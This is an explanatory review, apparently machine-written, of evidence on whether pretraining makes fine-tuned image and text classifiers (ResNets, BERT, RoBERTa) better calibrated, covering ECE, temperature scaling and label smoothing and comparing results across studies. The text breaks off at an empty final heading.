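# Does pretraining make fine-tuned classifiers better calibrated? Evidence from BERT, RoBERTa and image models

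## What calibration means for a fine-tuned classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A neural network classifier also assigns a probability to each label. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the classifier is right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 70% are correct. Calibration matters when people act on these probabilities. For example, if a clinic has a doctor review only the scans classified with low probability, it will miss every error made at 99%.

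Most people now build such a classifier by taking a network already trained on a very large general dataset (pretraining) and adapting it to their own task (fine-tuning). Studies from 2019 to 2023 tested whether pretraining makes the classifier's probabilities better calibrated, both on familiar data and on data from a new source. It often did, mostly on the new data, but ordinary fine-tuning removed part of the benefit and some of the results conflict.

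### From logits to a probability

Natural language inference is a standard test task in this literature. The input is a pair of sentences, and the classifier has to pick one of three labels: the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and "A man is making music", the right label is entailment. The network turns the text into a long list of numbers, and a small final layer turns that list into one raw score per label. These scores are the logits. They can be of any size, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

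$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits are (3, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier predicts the first label, and its confidence is the probability of that label, 0.84. An image classifier has the same kind of final layer, and only the network before it differs.

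The softmax formula turns any three numbers into positive numbers that add up to one, but this doesn't guarantee that an output of 0.84 means "right 84% of the time". Whether the outputs can be treated as probabilities depends on how the network's weights, the millions of adjustable numbers inside it, were set.

Training from scratch starts with random weights and uses only the task's labelled examples. Pretraining adds an earlier stage. For images, that stage is usually also classification, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For text, it needs no human labels. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, learned mainly by predicting words hidden from a text, a method called masked language modelling. Facebook trained its successor, RoBERTa, without BERT's second pretraining task and on about ten times as much text.

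Fine-tuning then replaces the final layer with a new one for the task and continues training on labelled examples, normally with small steps. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) uses a typical recipe. It puts a two-layer classifier on top of the pretrained network and updates the weights of both for at most five passes through the labelled data. People call this full fine-tuning because no weights are frozen.

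### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote down the ideal as a conditional probability:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test set can check this exactly, since confidence is continuous and hardly any two predictions share a value. The usual way round the problem is to sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds:

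$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.95 and gets 54 right, so its accuracy is 0.90 and the gap is 0.05. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.70 and gets 24 right, so its accuracy is 0.60 and the gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%. This classifier is overconfident, because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in both bins. But the formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so an underconfident classifier could also have an ECE of 7%.

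Studies differ in how many bins they use to compute ECE. Guo and colleagues used 15 of equal width, while Xiao and colleagues used 10, as did Desai and Durrett (2020) in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*. A small difference in ECE between two papers may therefore be partly due to binning, so comparisons within one paper are safer. ECE is still in use. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to 80 language models, and *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), on clinical data, describes it as the common measure.

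One study that matters a good deal for the question of pretraining reports a variant. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, squared the gaps before averaging and took the square root at the end, which gives the root-mean-square calibration error:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(Y=\hat{Y} \mid C=c) - c)^2\bigr]}$$

For the 100 predictions above, the RMS calibration error is √(0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.01), or about 7.4%. RMS error and ECE differ more when the miscalibration is concentrated in one bin. If 57 of the first 60 predictions were right (no gap) and only 21 of the other 40 were (a gap of 0.175), the ECE would still be 7%, but the RMS error would rise to 11%. RMS error is never smaller than ECE on the same bins, so an RMS figure from one paper is not directly comparable with an ECE from another. Hendrycks and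 colleagues also report a mean absolute error, which has the same form as ECE but uses adaptive bins.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A classifier that gives every prediction a confidence of 78% and is right 78% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. Confidence helps find errors when it is higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, whatever the exact values. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) treats this as a separate task, failure prediction. It underlies selective prediction, where a classifier abstains below a confidence threshold and leaves those cases to a person.

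The usual score for a ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Beyond ECE* (2026) cites the classic result that AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. A random ranking gives 50% on average and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Here the positive cases are the right predictions, and predictions are ranked by confidence. In the running example, 78 predictions are right and 22 are wrong, which makes 1,716 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The right prediction has the higher confidence in 864 pairs, the two tie in 708, and the wrong prediction has the higher confidence in 144. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 71%.

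Those 144 pairs are what the reversed pair proportion (RPP) counts. Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*, proposed it for text classifiers, and Xiao and colleagues took it over:

$$\text{RPP} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat{c}_i < \hat{c}_j,\; i \text{ right},\; j \text{ wrong}\bigr]$$

Lower is better. The example gives 144 / 10,000, or 1.4%. This looks small because the denominator includes every pair of predictions, even those where both are right. Of the pairs that could go wrong, 8.4% did.

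A classifier's accuracy directly affects its RPP, contrary to what Xin and colleagues write, because RPP divides the number of reversed pairs by $N^2$ rather than by the number of right-wrong pairs. If the share of right-wrong pairs that are reversed stayed at 8.4% while accuracy rose from 78% to 90%, RPP would fall from 1.4% to 0.8% with no improvement in the ranking. So when a more accurate model also has a lower RPP, some of the drop may come from its higher accuracy.

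### Softening the probabilities

Ordinary training tends to make classifiers overconfident. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. For logits of (3, 1, 0), with the first label correct, the loss is 0.17. Doubling the logits to (6, 2, 0) leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the probability from 0.84 to 0.98 and lowers the loss to 0.02. Guo and colleagues argue that once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, it keeps lowering the loss by raising its confidence. The network is right less often on new examples, so its confidence there exceeds its accuracy.

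Temperature scaling undoes this after training. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the logits (3, 1, 0) give a top probability of 0.84, as before. At $T = 2$ they become (1.5, 0.5, 0), and the top probability falls to 0.63. As $T$ grows, the three probabilities approach one third each, while a temperature below 1 raises the top probability. To find $T$, one freezes the network and picks the value that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels in a held-out set. Temperature does not change which label has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same.

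On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% with a single scaling factor. When they allowed a separate factor for each class, the fitted factors were nearly identical. A full matrix of factors overfitted the held-out set and left the ECE at 25.49%, higher than before scaling.

Temperature scaling depends on the held-out set. Guo and colleagues assume that this set comes from the same distribution as the test data, and a temperature that suits film reviews may not suit restaurant reviews. *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* (2020) lists two drawbacks of the method, its sensitivity to the quality of the held-out set and the loss of those examples for training.

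Temperature scaling can change how examples rank by confidence when there are three labels, contrary to a common belief that Xin and colleagues repeat. At $T = 1$, an example with logits (3, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.91 and one with logits (2, 0, −8) has 0.88. At $T = 2$, their confidences are 0.69 and 0.73, so the order is reversed. With two labels, the ranking stays the same because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits.

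Label smoothing changes the training targets, so unlike temperature scaling it affects the model's weights and can change which labels the classifier predicts. When the first of three labels is correct, the ordinary target is [1, 0, 0]. Finite logits can't produce these probabilities, so the loss keeps falling as the logits move apart. Label smoothing instead gives the correct label $1-\alpha$ and splits $\alpha$ equally among the others. Desai and Durrett used $\alpha = 0.1$, which makes the target [0.9, 0.05, 0.05]. The loss is then lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the target, at a gap of about 2.9 between the top logit and the others. Raising the top probability to 0.99 increases the loss from 0.39 to 0.54. For BERT and RoBERTa, Desai and Durrett found that temperature scaling improved calibration more on data from the training domain, while label smoothing usually improved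 it more on new domains.

### New domains and inputs with no right label

Test data are in-domain when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-domain when the source differs but the task and labels stay the same. For example, Xiao and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on IMDb film reviews and tested them on Yelp restaurant reviews. The labels "positive" and "negative" still apply to the Yelp reviews, so each prediction is either right or wrong and ECE can be computed in the same way.

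Out-of-distribution detection is a different problem, despite the similar name. The classifier receives inputs that belong to none of its classes, such as random noise or pictures of textures for a network trained to recognize only ten kinds of animal and vehicle. No answer can be correct, so there is no accuracy to compare with confidence. The goal is for confidence to be low enough to distinguish these inputs from normal ones. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that an out-of-distribution input gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one. They based the score on the top softmax probability.

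Calibration and out-of-domain detection can even conflict. If a classifier is right on 90% of film reviews and 90% of restaurant reviews, good calibration requires an average confidence of 90% on both, so its confidence may hardly help to tell the two sources apart. Desai and Durrett preferred calibration for a similar reason, since detection assumes a sharp line between domains and text often has none. A result on one problem is therefore weak evidence about the other, even when a paper reports both under the heading of uncertainty.

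### Two beliefs about large networks and pretraining

When the studies of pretrained classifiers began, two earlier papers had set the expectations.

Guo and colleagues found that larger modern networks are more overconfident. They had expected newer networks to be at least as well calibrated as older ones, which work from 2005 had found to be well calibrated on tasks with two labels. But on CIFAR-100, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. When they varied one thing at a time, ECE grew substantially with depth and with width. It also grew with weaker weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces overfitting. During part of one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss got worse, so the network was becoming more accurate as its probabilities deteriorated.

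Guo et al. found that larger networks tended to be more overconfident, but they wrote that they "cannot claim causality", and their experiments on size used a single type of image network on one dataset. If the same pattern held for text, BERT, with about 110 million weights, ought to have been more overconfident than the strongest older model that Desai and Durrett compared it with, which has about 4 million.

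Guo and colleagues included two networks pretrained on ImageNet, one fine-tuned to recognise bird species and the other car models. The networks' ECEs were 9.19% and 4.3%, both within the 4% to 10% that they describe as typical, so pretraining evidently did not guarantee good calibration. We can't tell whether it helped, because they did not train the same networks from scratch on the same birds and cars.

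The second belief, that pretraining mostly saves training time, came from *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018). The paper tested networks that find and outline objects in photographs. It scored them by average precision, a percentage that rises with the number of objects found and the accuracy of the outlines. With about 118,000 training images and a customary schedule of 180,000 steps, the pretrained network scored 40.3 and the one trained from scratch 36.8. After 540,000 steps they scored 41.1 and 41.3, so earlier comparisons had apparently stopped too soon. Even with 10,000 images the two scored about the same, 26.0 and 25.9, although the training settings had been tuned to suit the pretrained network.

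With less data than that, pretrained models did better than models trained from scratch, scoring 16.0 against 9.3 on 3,500 images and 9.9 against 3.5 on 1,000. He et al. concluded that pretraining speeds up learning but does not necessarily reduce overfitting unless the dataset is very small.

He and colleagues relied on detection accuracy alone when they questioned the benefit of ImageNet pretraining. Guo and colleagues had already shown that a network's probabilities can overfit while its accuracy still improves, so two detectors with the same average precision could differ widely in calibration. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that pretraining may add nothing to accuracy, but compared the confidence of image classifiers trained with and without it.

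## Controlled comparison: image classifiers with and without pretraining

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a 40-2 Wide ResNet, which has 40 layers and twice the usual width, with and without pretraining. They compared the results on three datasets of small photographs: CIFAR-100, the similar CIFAR-10 with ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes taken from ImageNet.

The networks trained from scratch started with random weights and ran for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. The pretrained networks first trained for 100 epochs on a downsampled copy of ImageNet. All their weights were then fine-tuned on the target images, for 10 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on Tiny ImageNet. Before the Tiny ImageNet runs, its 200 classes were removed from the pretraining data so that the network would not already have learned the classes in the test.

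| Measure (%) | Test set | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS calibration error (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| Mean absolute calibration error (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 10.3 | 2.5 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Out-of-distribution AUROC (higher is better) | CIFAR-10 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
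| | CIFAR-100 | 69.4 | 83.1 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 71.8 | 73.9 |

Pretraining cut the RMS calibration error by about half or more on every dataset. The effect was largest on CIFAR-100, where the typical gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about 10 percentage points to 2.5.

Some of the remaining error is probably noise. Hendrycks and colleagues used bins of 100 predictions, and the measured accuracy of a bin that small varies by chance. If a perfectly calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time in some bin, its measured accuracy there will typically be off by 4 points, because √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. Even that classifier would therefore score above zero, and the pretrained network's 3.6% on CIFAR-100 may be close to the lowest score possible with this measure. Noise can't explain the gap between the two networks, though. Noise is largest when accuracy is 50% in every bin,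 and removing that much would only lower the other network's 13.3% to about 12.3%.

The choice of pretraining data made little difference to calibration on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues measured an RMS calibration error of 2.9% with ImageNet pretraining and 3.1% with Places365, a collection of scene photographs, compared with 6.4% for training from scratch.

Temperature scaling further lowered the pretrained network's RMS calibration error on Tiny ImageNet, from 4.15% to 3.55%. Hendrycks and colleagues' most important omission is the temperature-scaled error of the network trained from scratch. Guo and colleagues had removed over 90% of a network's ECE on CIFAR-100 with temperature scaling alone, so it might have closed much of the gap between the two networks without pretraining.

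### Detecting inputs with no right label

The out-of-distribution results in the table are averages over eight kinds of input, and the paper's supplement gives the result for each. On CIFAR-10, the pretrained network had the higher AUROC for all eight, by 0.1 to 5.4 points.

On CIFAR-100, most of the 13.7-point gain from pretraining came from two kinds of random noise. The network trained from scratch scored 48.8% on one and 52.3% on the other, so its confidence distinguished noise from photographs about as well as chance. The pretrained network scored 96.5% and 98.8%. On the other six kinds of input, which include textures, house numbers and scenes, the network trained from scratch averaged 75.7% and the pretrained one 78.3%.

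When the normal images came from Tiny ImageNet, the pretrained network was better at detecting four kinds of anomalous images and worse at detecting four others. Excluding Gaussian noise, both networks averaged about 75%. Hendrycks and colleagues write that pretraining consistently improved detection. This is true of the averages, but the evidence for real photographs is much weaker than the evidence on calibration.

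### Short training as a rival explanation

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, but their two networks differed in more than the starting weights. They fine-tuned the pretrained network for 10 passes through the CIFAR training images, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.001. They trained the other network for 100 passes, probably with a learning rate of 0.1, the value the paper gives for its other runs from scratch.

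Guo and colleagues argue that large networks become overconfident by continuing to raise their confidence on examples they already get right. If so, a network trained for one tenth as long should be better calibrated whatever weights it starts from. Pretraining would then have improved calibration only by allowing training to stop early.

Only the network trained from scratch used dropout, which switches off a random 30% of its units at each training step to limit overfitting. This probably favoured training from scratch, so it makes the result for pretraining a little stronger.

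In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also gave a share of the training images wrong labels and measured test error at 11 levels of corruption. Pretraining lowered the average error from 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100. Networks trained for long on wrong labels memorize them, and the researchers suggested pretraining as a remedy because it needs only a short period of fine-tuning. They did not test whether short training also explains the calibration gain.

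The cause may not matter much to someone choosing how to build a classifier, since a pretrained network can be accurate after ten epochs and a randomly initialized one usually can't. But it matters a great deal to someone who fine-tunes for 100 epochs and expects the network to stay well calibrated. To separate the two explanations, one could fine-tune the pretrained network for 100 epochs, train the randomly initialized one for the same time, and compare their calibration at points during training where their accuracy is equal. The Places365 result can't separate them because it also came after short fine-tuning.

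The paper and its supplement also don't give the accuracy of the networks in the calibration table. Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments with unequal class sizes suggest that pretraining made this network more accurate. Even with the mildest imbalance, the CIFAR-10 error was 15.8% from scratch and 7.2% with pretraining. If the same was true of the calibration networks, part of the improvement in calibration may have come from being right more often at a similar level of confidence.

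Some recent evidence from outside image classification supports the concern about training time. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) covers models that predict physical quantities, so it measures calibration differently. After pretraining on low-fidelity data, calibration error was lowest near the start of training on high-fidelity data and then grew. One component of the error, on structures unlike those in training, reached about 80 within 100 epochs, compared with about 14 after 300 epochs without pretraining. In that case pretraining made calibration worsen faster, while the ranking of predictions by uncertainty kept improving.

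### More pretraining data, same calibration

Desai and Durrett studied the question in text classifiers in 2020. The next large study of image classifiers was *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021). It measured the calibration of 180 classifiers from 16 families, most of them pretrained, on ImageNet and on altered versions of it.

One model family, BiT, allowed a fairly clean test. Its models are ResNets, the general design that Hendrycks and colleagues used, and came in versions pretrained on 1.3 million images (ImageNet), 12.8 million (ImageNet-21k) and 300 million (JFT-300, which has noisier labels). After temperature scaling, the smallest model's ECEs were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively, and a larger model's were 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36%. More pretraining data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on their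 calibration.

These versions also differed in how long they had been pretrained, so Minderer and colleagues trained new BiT models and varied one factor at a time. The number of pretraining images again made no consistent difference. Longer pretraining made models more accurate and slightly worse calibrated. For the larger model, it lowered the error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised the ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.

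This result does not necessarily contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Hendrycks and colleagues compared models with and without pretraining, on tasks with at most 100,000 labelled images. Minderer and colleagues compared different amounts of pretraining, and their task was ImageNet, whose 1.3 million labelled images were also their smallest pretraining set. It seems likely that extra images add little to calibration when the task already supplies that many, much as He and colleagues found for the accuracy of object detectors. Minderer and colleagues also based their main comparison on ECE after temperature scaling, which removes general overconfidence, the kind of miscalibration that a shorter training run would be expected to reduce.

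Architecture mattered more than the amount of pretraining. Vision Transformers, which split an image into patches and process them with the same kind of network as BERT, had lower ECE than BiT models of the same accuracy. SimCLR, a ResNet pretrained without labels, had higher ECE. BiT's ECE was between the two regardless of its pretraining dataset. Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture is a major cause, though they call part of this speculation, and the model families differ in several other ways.

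They also found a problem with ECE that affects every comparison between models of unequal accuracy. With many bins, each bin holds few predictions, and the noise inflates ECE more for less accurate models. In the same set of BiT models, the more accurate ones had higher ECE with some bin counts and lower ECE with others.

### Small datasets and new sources of images

Pretraining may matter most when labelled images are scarce, as they often are in medicine. *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification* (Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues, 2023) compares three sizes of ResNet, each trained from random weights and from ImageNet weights. The study used 500 to 10,000 retinal scans graded for diabetic eye disease, and the same number of tissue images labelled for tumours.

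On the retinal scans, pretraining clearly improved accuracy, but its effect on calibration depended on the measure. ECE results were mixed, while the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, was generally better with pretraining. The two measures can disagree because the Brier score also improves with accuracy. On a task with two equally common labels, a classifier that always gives both labels 50% has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.5. One that is always 95% confident and right 90% of the time has an ECE of 5% but a much better Brier score of about 0.19.

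Some of the networks trained from scratch were better calibrated than the pretrained ones, though much less accurate. On a set of only 317 chest X-rays, pretraining improved accuracy, but calibration showed no clear trend. This comparison held the architecture fixed, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, but its results were much less favourable to pretraining.

*Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) supports the same conclusion for larger amounts of pretraining. For chest X-rays and mammograms, the size of the pretraining set had little effect on ECE. For skin photographs, more pretraining data improved calibration, though all the models were well calibrated on that task. ECE differed more between the three tasks than between the models.

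Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that pretraining improves calibration, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, from animal photographs to mammograms, starting some from random weights and others from large pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINOv2. They then tested the models on data from the original source and from a different one, such as another scanner. The pretrained models were better calibrated on both kinds of data, and on new sources they had better ECE and Brier scores.

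Two details make this more convincing than the 2019 comparison. Roschewitz and colleagues applied one of the strongest recalibration methods in their study to the models trained from scratch, and the pretrained models still had lower errors on new sources. They also kept the version of each from-scratch network that was most accurate on held-out images, so they did not train it for too long, although that version may not be the best calibrated. They credit pretraining rather than the pretrained models' larger size, based on a separate test of model size. However, their averages compare different architectures, and each pretrained model had its own training recipe.

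### Underconfident models

Some recent pretrained image models are underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their confidence implies. This is the opposite of the fault Guo and colleagues described. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet, and found that the recent models were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, against 81.8% and 3.8% for an older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer.

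On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected by the original method, the ECE of the recent models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1. The drop does not necessarily mean the recent models are robust, because ECE can fall when an underconfident model becomes less accurate. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 88% on clean images, a gap of 8 points. If blurring the images lowers its accuracy to 80% and its confidence to 77%, the gap shrinks to 3 points even though the model is wrong more often.

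Minderer and colleagues had seen the same pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their study trained with label smoothing, and warned that such models are not better calibrated in general. The improvement on distorted images disappeared after temperature scaling. Hekler and colleagues similarly found that temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE on heavily distorted images by up to 3.4 points.

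Pretraining on a large collection can't be the whole cause of the underconfidence. All three recent models were pretrained this way, but so was the older Vision Transformer, which used nearly the same images and was not underconfident. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data and training methods as possible causes but do not separate their effects.

When they fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained models on four medical datasets, ECE again rose with the error rate, as it usually does. They think this suggests that the earlier robustness came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. On the medical datasets, the convolutional networks ResNet and ConvNeXt, which slide small filters across the image, were better calibrated than the transformers. Minderer and colleagues had found the opposite on ImageNet.

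### What the network learned from

Several studies have reached different conclusions about which kind of pretraining gives the best calibration. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2020) found that, among networks pretrained without human labels, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were also better calibrated on new tasks, though the link weakened after temperature scaling.

*Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) reports that networks pretrained with labels generally had higher ECE on medical tasks than those pretrained without them. Minderer and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNet, where SimCLR was worse calibrated than ResNets trained with labels. The medical study also found that pretraining on medical images mostly gave lower ECE than other pretraining, and that temperature scaling and label smoothing did not consistently close the gap.

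In the medical study, label-pretrained networks still had higher ECE under linear probing, which trains only a new final layer and keeps the rest of the network frozen. Because the pretrained layers weren't fine-tuned at all, the time spent fine-tuning them can't explain this result, and at least some of the difference must come from what the networks learned in pretraining.

Specialized pretraining did less well on satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares 16 frozen networks, each with the same kind of final layer, some pretrained on satellite images and others on general photographs. The two groups showed no meaningful difference in calibration on clean images. On corrupted images, the satellite-pretrained networks had higher ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption type and severity, and they tended to be overconfident. The networks also differed in architecture and size, so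 the type of pretraining may not be the cause.

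## Comparisons with older text classifiers: BERT and RoBERTa

Comparisons of text classifiers are mostly looser than the one in the 2019 image study. Researchers compared BERT and RoBERTa with the smaller networks used before them, so the models differed in size and design as well as in pretraining. Desai and Durrett did the main study of this kind.

### Four models on three tasks

The two older models were Decomposable Attention (DA), with 382,000 weights, and the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM), with about 4 million. Desai and Durrett list both as LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. BERT and RoBERTa, with about 110 million weights each, are transformers, which relate every word in a text to all the others at once.

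Every model learned a task from one source, and Desai and Durrett then tested it on that source and on a second one:

- For natural language inference, the training source was SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. The new source was MNLI, which has the same kind of pairs from several genres of writing and speech.
- For paraphrase detection, the models learned from Quora Question Pairs (QQP) to tell whether two questions mean the same thing. The new source, TwitterPPDB, has pairs of tweets and counts two tweets as paraphrases if they share a link.
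- For commonsense reasoning, the models had to pick the most plausible continuation of a sentence from four candidates. They learned this from SWAG. The new source was HellaSWAG, whose examples exploit statistical biases in pretrained models.

The training sets held 549,368 examples for SNLI, 363,871 for QQP and 73,547 for SWAG. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for up to three epochs, stopping early if results on held-out data got worse. The table shows averages over five runs, before any correction such as temperature scaling.

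| Test data | Measure (%) | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | Accuracy | 84.63 | 88.32 | 90.04 | 91.23 |
| | ECE | 1.02 | 1.33 | 2.54 | 1.93 |
| MNLI (out-of-domain) | Accuracy | 57.12 | 60.91 | 73.52 | 78.79 |
| | ECE | 8.79 | 12.78 | 7.03 | 3.62 |
| QQP (in-domain) | Accuracy | 85.85 | 87.75 | 90.27 | 91.11 |
| | ECE | 3.37 | 3.65 | 2.71 | 2.33 |
| TwitterPPDB (out-of-domain) | Accuracy | 83.36 | 84.00 | 87.63 | 86.72 |
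| | ECE | 9.79 | 8.38 | 8.51 | 9.55 |
| SWAG (in-domain) | Accuracy | 46.80 | 52.09 | 79.40 | 82.45 |
| | ECE | 5.98 | 7.01 | 2.49 | 1.76 |
| HellaSWAG (out-of-domain) | Accuracy | 32.48 | 32.08 | 34.48 | 41.68 |
| | ECE | 40.37 | 19.57 | 12.62 | 11.93 |

According to the abstract, the pretrained models' out-of-domain calibration error can be up to 3.5 times lower than the baselines'. That figure matches the ratio between ESIM's ECE (12.78%) and RoBERTa's (3.62%) on MNLI, the largest in the table. On the same data, BERT's ECE was only 1.8 times lower than ESIM's.

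On TwitterPPDB, pretraining did not clearly improve calibration. ESIM had the lowest ECE of the four models, at 8.38%, while RoBERTa's was 9.55%. The labels may be part of the reason, since two tweets can share a link without meaning the same thing. Any model that confidently and correctly rejects such a pair would be marked wrong.

In-domain, the small models were better calibrated on SNLI, where DA had an ECE of 1.02% and RoBERTa had 1.93%. A difference of less than one point matters little in practice, and some of it may be noise. With the 4,923 examples in the SNLI test set, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE between 0.5% and 1%. The pretrained models had lower ECE on QQP and SWAG.

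Part of their advantage came from making fewer mistakes. A classifier that was 100% confident in every prediction would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so ECE divided by error rate roughly measures how close a model comes to that extreme. On QQP, the ratio was 0.24 for DA, 0.30 for ESIM, 0.28 for BERT and 0.26 for RoBERTa. On SWAG, all four ratios were between 0.10 and 0.15. BERT and RoBERTa therefore had lower ECE on these two datasets roughly in proportion to their lower error rates. On SNLI, their ratios were 0.26 and 0.22, worse than DA's 0.07 and ESIM's 0.11.

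Accuracy explains calibration least well on HellaSWAG. All four models were wrong on more than half of its examples, and BERT was only about two points more accurate than DA. But the ratio was 0.60 for DA, 0.29 for ESIM, 0.19 for BERT and 0.20 for RoBERTa. If DA was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 73%, though it was right less than a third of the time. BERT's average confidence was at most 47%.

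This result is less solid than it looks because of how the test set was made. Desai and Durrett split each development set in half, using one half for development and the other as the test set. They published results on both halves for BERT and RoBERTa. On HellaSWAG, RoBERTa's accuracy was 59.03% on the development half and 41.68% on the test half, and its ECE was 5.71% and 11.93%. BERT's ECE was 2.24% and 12.62%. Two random halves of about 5,000 examples each should differ in accuracy by about one point, so these halves evidently contained different kinds of example. There are no development results for DA and ESIM, so we can't tell how large the gap between them and the pretrained models was on the easier half.

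### What else differed between the models

Calling DA and ESIM "not pretrained" is slightly misleading, because both start from GloVe word vectors. GloVe gives each word a fixed list of numbers, computed in advance from a very large body of text, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. BERT's pretraining covers the whole network, including the layers that adjust each word's representation to its sentence. Desai and Durrett therefore compared two kinds of pretraining, and their study can't show how a network without any would have done.

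If Guo and colleagues' finding about image networks applies here, BERT's much larger size should have worsened its calibration, so the table may understate the benefit of pretraining. Desai and Durrett found that ESIM, the larger of the two older models, had a higher in-domain ECE than DA on all three tasks. But the differences were only 0.3 to 1.0 points, and there were only two models. On new sources, DA's ECE was higher in two of three cases. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) questions whether conclusions from convolutional image networks apply to pretrained language models, partly because those models don't start from random weights.

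Desai and Durrett applied temperature scaling to BERT and RoBERTa but gave no scaled results for DA or ESIM. The 2019 image study had the same gap. A single temperature fitted on held-out SNLI examples might have removed some of ESIM's 12.78% calibration error on MNLI, though probably not all of it, since those examples don't come from MNLI. Without that result, the size of the pretraining effect is uncertain.

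BERT and RoBERTa are a closer match, with the same architecture and nearly the same size, but RoBERTa saw far more text in pretraining. It had the lower ECE on all three training sources and on two of the three new ones; the exception was TwitterPPDB. Desai and Durrett credit its more thorough pretraining, but they also fine-tuned the two models differently. They used a weight decay of 0.1 for RoBERTa and none for BERT, and RoBERTa's learning rate was half of BERT's. Guo and colleagues found that weaker weight decay raises ECE in image networks, so some of RoBERTa's lead may come from the fine-tuning settings.

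### Accuracy drops and anomaly detection

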